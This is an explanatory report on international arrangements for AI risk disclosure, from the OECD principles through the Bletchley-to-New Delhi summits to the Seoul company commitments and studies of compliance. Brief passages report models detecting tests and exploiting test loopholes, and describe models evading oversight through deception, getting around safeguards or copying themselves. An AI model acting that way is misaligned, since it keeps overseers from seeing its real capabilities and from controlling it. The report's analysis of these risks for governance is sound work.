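# International frameworks for AI risk disclosure and accountability: existing efforts and proposals

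## What international AI risk disclosure means

International AI risk disclosure means sharing information across national borders, with governments, international bodies or the public, about an AI model's dangers, test results, safeguards and past incidents. Almost all of this information starts with a small number of companies. Accountability means that an identified company or government has to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose a consequence. It depends on disclosure, because even a powerful regulator can do little if it never learns what happened, but disclosure can occur without accountability, as when a company publishes a long safety report that nobody has the power to question. Since 2023, governments have pursued both through summits, voluntary codes, company commitments, European law and United Nations bodies.

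### Frontier models and the countries that build them

Most of these efforts concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate a computer, whereas a narrow system might only rank search results. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on contributors from Chinese technology companies and European research institutes, defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power. It also includes agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. Laws usually need a more precise definition, and some rules set a threshold for the computing power used in training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an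 assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, that such a threshold misses the capability developers now also gain by using more computing power while a model works on its answer.

Most notable AI models come from the United States and China. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. An earlier Stanford HAI count, from February 2026, had 50 from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is a broader term than "frontier", since it also covers models that are historically important or heavily cited. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier, compared with a changing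 group of dozens of Chinese developers. Companies made over 90% of the notable models, but for several of the largest, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they no longer publish the training code, the size of the model or how long training took.

Bengio and colleagues note that companies build an AI system in one jurisdiction and offer it in others, so harm may occur far from where the developers work. Services in healthcare, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, so one flaw can cause failures in many places at once. Open-weight models add to the problem because their developers post the parameters for anyone to download and cannot recall them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones at about four months. If dangerous skills appear in open-weight models after the same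 lag as general ability, a hazard that one company finds in testing could be on laptops and rented servers worldwide within half a year. Dangerous skills may not follow that schedule, however, since developers can filter the training data.

This does not prove that every rule has to be international. Bengio and colleagues also list slow negotiations, less room for countries to experiment with different rules, and limits on national sovereignty as drawbacks of coordination. But a country acting alone has no authority over some developers, and firms can move to wherever the rules are lightest.

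### What a developer can disclose

AI developers know what data they used, which safety problems arose during training and how their models performed in internal tests. They keep much of this information private, partly for ordinary reasons such as protecting trade secrets and security. An outsider might want four different things from developers, and an arrangement that secures one can easily leave out the others.

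A risk assessment before release is the developer's own judgement of what harm a model could do, how likely that harm is and whether the safeguards are good enough. A safety case is a demanding version of this, in which the developer sets out a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. An assessment made before release may still come after the model is in use, because companies use new models in their own research before customers see them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's statement that its staff used the Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. They want developers to report on internal use too, with details such as how long a model runs without a person steering it and what share of the changes to the training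 process a human expert reviews.

Evaluation results are findings from tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon or find security holes in software. Developers commonly publish some of them in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Results are easier to check than a judgement, but they can mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability can go undetected. Someone who receives only a score, without knowing how the test was designed or how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous capabilities, cannot tell whether a reassuring result reflects a safe model or a weak test. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the model to check, because that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

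Reports of incidents and near misses cover events that actually happened. The World Internet Conference's definition of an AI incident requires injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. It therefore excludes near misses, which are events that could have caused grave harm but did not. Near misses may teach as much as incidents, but they leave no victim to complain. The Conference also examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It warns against treating the sample as a ranking, and some countries may have arrangements that they do not publish.

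Concerns raised by employees differ from other disclosures because management does not choose their content. An engineer who believes that managers have ignored an alarming test result needs someone outside the company to tell, and protection against dismissal afterwards. The engineer may also be wrong, so the recipient needs enough access and expertise to check. Some governance frameworks now include whistleblower protections, which Bengio and colleagues link to how much AI development happens out of public view.

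### Who receives it

Publication lets anyone compare companies and hold them to their earlier statements. However, Charnock and colleagues worry that details of safeguards could help attackers get around them, and that news of one company shifting its computing power towards internal research could push rivals to do the same. They propose giving the public summaries and sending the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted outside evaluators through secure channels. Some facts, such as which earlier model a new one derives from, could go to regulators first and to everyone after a short delay. The arrangement seems sensible, but the public would have to rely on regulators to read what they receive.

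A regulator is a public authority with legal power over the developer, so unlike an interested reader, it can ask follow-up questions and require answers. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and to send the state quarterly summaries. However, Charnock and colleagues find that the law does not specify what information about internal use a summary must contain.

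Other governments have the weakest position. A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta usually has no authority over a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. It can read what the company publishes, hope that the company's home government passes on the rest, or rely on the company's goodwill. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes an example of such goodwill from one developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and how it will respond. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company writes, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". The assessors gave this commitment half marks because it was vague. It also doesn't specify which governments count as appropriate, which is what matters to a country without a frontier developer of its own.

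### Legal forms, from weakest to strongest

A declaration is a joint statement by governments. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is an example, and like most such texts it creates no legal duties. A voluntary code lists practices for companies to follow. The G7, a group of large democracies, issued the Hiroshima code in 2023. Organisations may report on how they carry it out under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, but they don't have to. A company commitment is a promise by a named company, so outsiders can at least compare it with what the company does. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

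A framework convention makes the duties legally binding. It is a treaty that sets general obligations and leaves the detail to national law or later agreements. It binds states, so it affects a developer only when a state passes or applies its own law. Regulation with fines applies to developers directly. An authority can demand documents and penalise a company that withholds them. The European Union's AI Act is an example of this kind of regulation.

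This order is rough, because a precise commitment from a company that cares about its reputation may well produce more information than a vaguely worded convention. But the stronger forms give somebody the right to insist on disclosure.

Treaties also take effect in stages, and announcements tend to come at the first. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not bind a state to its terms. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, by signing, a state expresses its willingness to continue the treaty-making process and becomes entitled to ratify. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must also refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Ratification is the act by which the state consents to be bound. South Africa's Department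 of International Relations and Cooperation defines entry into force as the moment the treaty becomes legally binding on its parties, and many treaties require a minimum number of ratifications first. If a treaty obliged states to make developers report serious incidents, a state that had only signed it would not yet have to pass a reporting law. Even a state that had ratified it might not have to, if too few others had done so.

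### Four questions, tried on the OECD AI Principles

Arrangements with similar language can differ a great deal in what they require. Four questions bring the differences out:

1. Who belongs?
2. What must members or companies disclose, and to whom?
3. Who checks?
4. What follows a failure?

Ministers of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The principles were the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

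Forty-two countries adopted the OECD's AI principles in 2019 (AIhub, *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*), and the law firm White & Case's *AI Watch* counted 46 governments by July 2021. The OECD includes the United States but not China. A month after the adoption, leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text. This was a weaker commitment than adhering to the OECD Recommendation itself.

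The OECD Recommendation on AI, as revised in 2024, says that "AI actors", meaning organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate AI, should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". This includes a system's capabilities and limitations, the fact that a person is dealing with an AI system and, where feasible, the data and reasoning behind a decision, so that people harmed by the decision can challenge it. The information is therefore meant for users and those affected, and the Recommendation does not require AI actors to send test results or incident reports to a government. The closest provision is its accountability principle, which calls on AI actors to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can respond to inquiry, but does not specify who may inquire.

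An OECD committee reports to the organisation's governing council on how the Recommendation is working. OECD (2024) is the first such review and covers implementation, dissemination and continued relevance. It concluded that the Principles were a useful reference for national policy and needed updating, but it did not audit developers. The next review is due within five years of the 2024 revision, with later ones at least every ten years, which is slow for a field where Mozilla measures the gap between closed and open models in months.

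The OECD can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, but the ministers chose a Recommendation. The OECD describes a Recommendation as "not legally binding" and as a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to meet. A government that fails to meet it faces no legal consequences.

### Where matters stood before 2023

In November 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted the other large agreement of the period, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. They included China and the United Kingdom, as Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reported. China had not joined the OECD Recommendation. The United States had, but it was outside UNESCO from the end of 2018 until 2023. The values in the two texts overlapped heavily. According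 to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), UNESCO's members wanted everyone involved in an AI system to respect human rights, ensure safety and security, and increase transparency. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that states could apply the text on a "voluntary" basis. The EU's AI Act was still a draft. Governments had agreed on what good conduct looked like, but neither Recommendation obliged a developer to tell anyone about a dangerous test result or an accident.

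## 2023 to 2026: the summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the United Kingdom invited governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park for a summit on the dangers of the most capable models. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and the series became known as the Bletchley process. Only the first was called an "AI Safety Summit". The later ones were called the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit.

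Governments issued six main texts at these meetings, all of them non-binding.

| Text | Date | Who signed | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU, with companies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
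| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

China signed the three broadest texts but none of the three that cover government testing, safety institutes or risk thresholds. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only texts that both the United States and China signed.

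### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries signed the first summit declaration, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK Government published. They included India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, as well as the United States and China, where developers build most notable models. The signatories agreed that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", because people might misuse a model or it might not do what its developers intended. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. New Zealand joined them in October 2024.

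Under the declaration, developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing. On disclosure, governments only "encourage" all relevant actors to be transparent, as the context allows, about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. A company could do that by publishing a testing policy without releasing any test results. The declaration names no recipient for the information and sets no deadline. The pressure before the meeting was more direct. A minister told the UK Parliament that the government had used the run-up to encourage leading developers to publish their safety policies.

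On the second day, a smaller group met without China. Leaders of ten countries and the EU joined executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The chair's summary, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), has the most specific plan to come out of Bletchley. Each government would take a growing role in making sure that outsiders test the frontier models its own companies develop. The tests would take place before and after release and cover national security, public safety and harm to society. Governments would "plan" to share the outcomes with other countries where the model will be used.

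That last part could have mattered a great deal to countries without a frontier developer. Kenya and Indonesia were not in the smaller group, but people there use the models, so the plan would in principle have given both countries test results they had no power to demand. However, governments would share results only where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", and the government holding the results would presumably decide when those conditions were met.

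In a press release, the UK Government presented the plan as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models are safe. That describes the principle fairly, but although companies agreed to collaborate on testing, nothing in the summary obliged them to hand over a model before release or to delay a release if the tests went badly. The governments' commitments were also voluntary, since they would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances".

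The United Kingdom did at least create a body that could run such tests, the AI Safety Institute, which it launched at the summit. The institute's first task was to build an evaluation process in time for the models due in 2024. The United States announced its own institute that week, and *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts both institutes among the summit's major tangible results.

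### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom organised the second summit about six months later. Leaders of the ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing plan issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024). They supported the creation of more safety institutes and noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had made at the summit. In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they promised to coordinate their work on safety science, which led to a network of institutes. The declaration does not mention whether any government had shared a test result with another since Bletchley.

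The next day's text had more signatories and described the dangers more precisely. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Compared with the Bletchley list, the signatories included Mexico and New Zealand but not Brazil, China or Ireland. China had sent representatives to Seoul. *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, an analysis from autumn 2024 by the think tank Brookings, calls China's reasons for not signing unclear, but suggests that Beijing may have been reluctant to endorse what it saw as a Western-centred approach.

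The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to a non-state group that wants chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. The Bletchley Declaration had referred only to "issues of control", so the ministers' description gave developers a clearer idea of what to look for.

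They also promised to work on risk thresholds, the points at which a danger would be severe unless the developer added safeguards. If governments agreed, for example, that being able to help a small group produce a nerve agent meets the threshold, they could ask every developer whose model has that capability which safeguards it uses, and compare the answers. Without a shared threshold, each company decides for itself what is too dangerous, and two companies could describe similar test results in different terms.

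The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* described this as a commitment to agree on limits, but the ministers promised only to try to have proposals ready to discuss. Because that promise had a subject and a date, it was probably the easiest of the whole summit series to check.

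The ministers planned to share best practices and "evaluation datasets" for testing, where appropriate. A dataset of test questions is useful to a government that can access a model and run the test, but a government without access would learn more from the results, which the smaller group at Bletchley had planned to share.

### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the joint statement, which is separate from the Paris Call of November 2026. The joint statement had about twice as many signatories as the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and China returned as a signatory. Most of the newcomers were European, such as Poland and Sweden, but Morocco, Senegal, South Africa, Cambodia, Thailand and Uruguay also signed for the first time.

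The statement marked a change of subject. Its list of priorities begins with making AI accessible, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and goes on to innovation and industrial development, jobs, and the environment. The founding members of a new platform for "public interest AI" would support open and shared projects. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and wanted a network of observatories to study its effects on work. These priorities require almost nothing of frontier developers, although for a country with little computing power they may well be more pressing than testing a Californian model for biological weapons risks.

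The statement still addresses safety in one short paragraph. It praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments made there, and promises to keep addressing AI's risks to the reliability of information and to "continue the work on AI transparency". It does not mention the Seoul ministers' thresholds, which were due for discussion by this date, or weapons or models that evade oversight. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) includes a note that the statement covers only civil uses of AI, as at previous summits. That does not explain these omissions, because the Seoul text had dealt with civilian models that terrorists might misuse.

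Business Standard reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement. A British government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address hard questions about national security. Vice President JD Vance came closest to giving an American explanation in a speech at the summit, where he warned instead that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

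The statement was non-binding, but the refusal meant the promise to continue work on transparency lacked the backing of the country with the most frontier developers.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit was the first in the series in the Global South and attracted the most signatories. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations when the text came out on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States and the United Kingdom signed this time, as did China, Russia and Iran.

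The signatories could all agree on the New Delhi declaration partly because it requires so little of them. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "transparency" or "frontier". Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices that anyone may use. The commons could help a small country examine a system it wants to buy, but it does not give that country information that a developer has decided to withhold.

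The declaration does not name any of the three earlier summits or describe what happened to the Bletchley testing plan, the Seoul thresholds or the Paris observatories.

The American signature was not a sign of support for stronger international rules either. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his New Delhi address and encouraged other countries to build their own AI capabilities on top of American technology. According to Nolan, China and the United States together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so for many of the signatories the alternative would be Chinese technology.

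Frontier developers made separate promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with four Indian organisations and no Chinese developer. The companies agreed to analyse how people use their systems and publish anonymous, aggregate figures so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) adds that participants would be free to choose their own tools and methods, which will make their results harder to compare.

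The first of these is a promise to disclose information, and it continues the interest in work that governments showed in Paris. But figures on how many accountants use a chatbot don't show whether the model can help someone attack a power grid. Testing in more languages might help with safety if a model's safeguards turn out to work less well in Bengali than in English. However, the stated aim is to make systems effective for more people, and a company could do that without examining safeguards.

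### The International AI Safety Report

An international, independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI came out of Bletchley and has continued through all these changes of theme. The chair announced in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) that the countries present would support the report. The British government commissioned it and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning, to lead it.

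Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 for the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi, with two shorter updates in between. Independent researchers review the available evidence and write the text. Governments and international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts but do not control the content. Brookings compares the project to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. One difference is that governments approve that panel's summaries line by line. Bengio's writers are freer to say things a government dislikes, but no government has committed itself to their findings.

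The report has no legal right to companies' test results or internal documents, so it relies mostly on what developers and outside researchers publish. If a company finds a dangerous capability and keeps quiet, the report may miss it, and the company faces no penalty for withholding the information from the report. The report can still compare public evidence, explain it to officials who have no technical staff, and point out where evidence is missing.

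Brookings also raised the concern in 2024 that AI moves too fast for a yearly assessment modeled on those for climate change, and recommended something more frequent and less formal. The shorter updates partly address this. The lack of political attention is a bigger problem. The Seoul ministers had welcomed the report's interim version and looked forward to the final one, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions the report.

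### Whether the summits worked

Critics say the summits produce statements that nobody follows up. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained after New Delhi that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. Nolan found that the event often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting, and some policymakers traced the shift from governance to commerce to the Paris summit. In commercial terms the event was a success for India, whose electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology over the following two years.

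There were also early doubts about the kind of testing the summits encouraged. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* quoted research in which many evaluators said that current practice serves companies better than it serves the public or regulators. Large firms had commercial reasons to prioritize testing for performance and embarrassing problems over testing for problems that might do more damage to society. If that is right, voluntary disclosure would leave some of the most important questions unanswered even if a company published all its test results.

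Defenders of the summits point to the institutions that came out of them. Brookings considered national safety institutes the most concrete outcome, and by autumn 2024 it could list seven countries that had set one up: the United Kingdom, the United States, South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France. These institutes employ people who can examine a model, which most governments could not do in 2022. But Brookings noted that the institutes were not regulators, and that a network of them would need agreed risk thresholds to make much difference. It considered the summit process fragile and thought its success would depend on staying focused on safety, a standard that the Paris and New Delhi texts do not meet.

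Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risks, was more hopeful about New Delhi. He called it a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all, and hoped these would start a process leading to binding agreements. The record so far gives limited support for this hope. Singh et al., in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India collection, trace a shift from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. The governments' texts became more specific about disclosure of dangers between Bletchley and Seoul, then much less specific after Seoul.

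Both sides have a point, because governments kept the promises that a single country could carry out with its own money and staff, but did worse on those that needed several governments to agree on what to ask of companies. Britain opened its institute and paid for a report, and each planned host held its summit. By the Paris summit, however, the texts no longer included shared thresholds, and none of the later declarations reports on the plan to pass test results to other countries. Some results may have been shared privately, since those about weapons or cyberattacks are sensitive, but the public and most signatories would have no way of knowing.

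The Bletchley Declaration shows that the United States and China can both sign a text with substance. It warned of catastrophic harm and gave developers special responsibility for preventing it. But the two countries have not both signed a summit text that specifies which capabilities are too dangerous or who should receive test results.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* calls it the fifth international summit on AI governance. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, in August 2026 to run the preparations.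 The budget is close to six million francs, and according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), sponsors are to have no influence.

Early signs suggest that the Geneva summit will mix the series' two halves. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, wants the summit to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects, which Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) describes as its most important goal. Rösti also said that no country can answer the open questions about AI regulation alone. In La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), he called for governance that works in practice, with all countries taking part and closer links between rule-making and science. A La Télé headline from the same summer described the Swiss position as "minimal governance" of AI.

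The Swiss plans published by September 2026 do not revive the Seoul thresholds or require developers to report anything. However, the Geneva summit will be the first at which governments can check whether the companies published the usage figures they promised in New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

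## 2024 to 2026: the company commitments and testing network begun in Seoul

At the Seoul summit, governments promised only to work on shared risk thresholds, but 16 companies promised on the first day, 21 May 2024, to set and publish their own. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists nine American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other signatories were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China.

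Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. That made three Chinese signatories, although China's government had signed none of the Seoul texts.

### What the companies promised

The Seoul commitments have eight clauses, and the first four describe how a company should handle a dangerous model. Suppose a company is training a model that might be able to break into a well-protected corporate network by itself. Under clause I, the company assesses that risk before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should also consider, as appropriate, tests by outsiders such as independent evaluators or its home government.

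Under clause II, the company sets its own threshold for intolerable risk. It should explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of situations that would cross it. Clause III covers safeguards, including security for the parameters of unreleased models, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's filters.

Clause IV is the strongest. The company decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches the threshold, and continues only if it judges that safeguards bring the risk back below that threshold. If none can, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The weakness is that the same company sets the threshold, tests the model and judges the result. The two governments' text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which at least rules out thresholds too vague to test.

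In Clause V, companies promise to keep improving how they carry out the earlier commitments. Clause VI comes under the heading of accountability, but it covers roles, responsibilities and resources inside the company and gives outsiders no right to ask questions.

The last two clauses deal with disclosure. Under clause VII, companies tell the public how they are carrying out the other clauses, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should share the more sensitive details, as appropriate, with trusted actors, including the government of the country where they are headquartered. Clause VIII asks companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their risks, their safety framework and whether they follow it, so a company could satisfy the clause by stating that no outsiders are involved.

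Companies were to publish all of this in a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why. The commitments are voluntary, with no body to check compliance and no penalty for breaking them.

### Who kept the promise

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracked the original 16 signatories. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, the tracker showed that six companies had fully met the commitments after the deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The Midas Project (2025) judged companies on every component of the commitments and named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among those that had missed at least one.

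METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tracks which companies have published a framework. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed 12 companies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

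These counts can be reconciled. Ten of METR's 12 companies were among the original 16, and the tracker also rated ten of the 16 as fully or partly compliant. Only six were fully compliant, because others, such as Meta and xAI, had published a framework that, in The Midas Project's view, left part of the promise unmet. A minister could therefore cite a source for saying either that ten of the 16 had published or that six had complied.

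None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that two other large Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. The Seoul commitments had therefore given governments no frameworks to consult about risks from Chinese models.

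Stelling's team, from the non-profit SaferAI, also did the most detailed assessment of what the 12 frameworks contain. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

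Those scores are low partly because the standard is high. Airlines and reactor operators developed their practices over decades, often after accidents. But the team also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best practice any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion, so most companies could have scored much higher by copying practices already in use at the others.

Several of the criteria correspond to Seoul clauses, so the individual scores matter more than the totals. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could check. They relied mostly on words like "severe" and "acceptable", which is hard to reconcile with clause II. Clause IV is firm on pausing development, but most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider". Safeguards against loss of control were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median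 score of 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

Company promises to involve outsiders varied widely. G42 committed to yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it followed procedure, not whether its safeguards worked. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mentioned outside expertise without committing to an independent audit. G42 also promised to give more detailed information to the government of the United Arab Emirates, and Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needed stronger protections. Both promises favour the home government, as the Seoul text does.

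Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company with good practices but a thin framework would score badly. A company's practices can also be weaker than its framework. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, where such results normally appear. The team also disclosed a conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

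### The earlier White House commitments

Fifteen companies had already agreed to eight similar voluntary commitments with the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies at Seoul affirmed a list of current best practices that matches those eight almost item for item, including testing by people who try to make a model misbehave and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. A study of the White House commitments is therefore good evidence of what the Seoul list was likely to achieve.

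*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a peer-reviewed study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and assessed each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

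The average company met just over half of the indicators (53.3% in the results, 54% in the abstract). OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% and Apple lowest with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that signed two months later. The study attributes this gap to the early signatories' ordinary business already fitting the commitments better. If so, the scores may overstate the effect of the promises.

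Security for model parameters was the weakest area, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. The abstract gives the average as 17% and the results section as 22.9%. The higher figure cannot be right, because with 11 zeros and no company above 66.7%, the average could not exceed 21%. Rewards for outside reports of flaws were the second-weakest area, at 34.4%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the US government, through agreements that let the American safety institute test their models. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by that institute, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies shared such information through the consortium.

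A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish any. A company with excellent security that it prefers not to describe could therefore score zero. But the scoring was generous in places. Meta earned the child-protection point for its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

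Eight companies appear in both this study and the SaferAI assessment.

| Company | White House indicators met | SaferAI framework score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two columns rank the companies in nearly the same order, although one team looked for evidence of any action and the other compared written policies with those of nuclear power stations. This agreement suggests that the gap between the most and least forthcoming companies is real, and that a voluntary system leaves it in place. The scores do not show that companies broke half or two-thirds of their promises.

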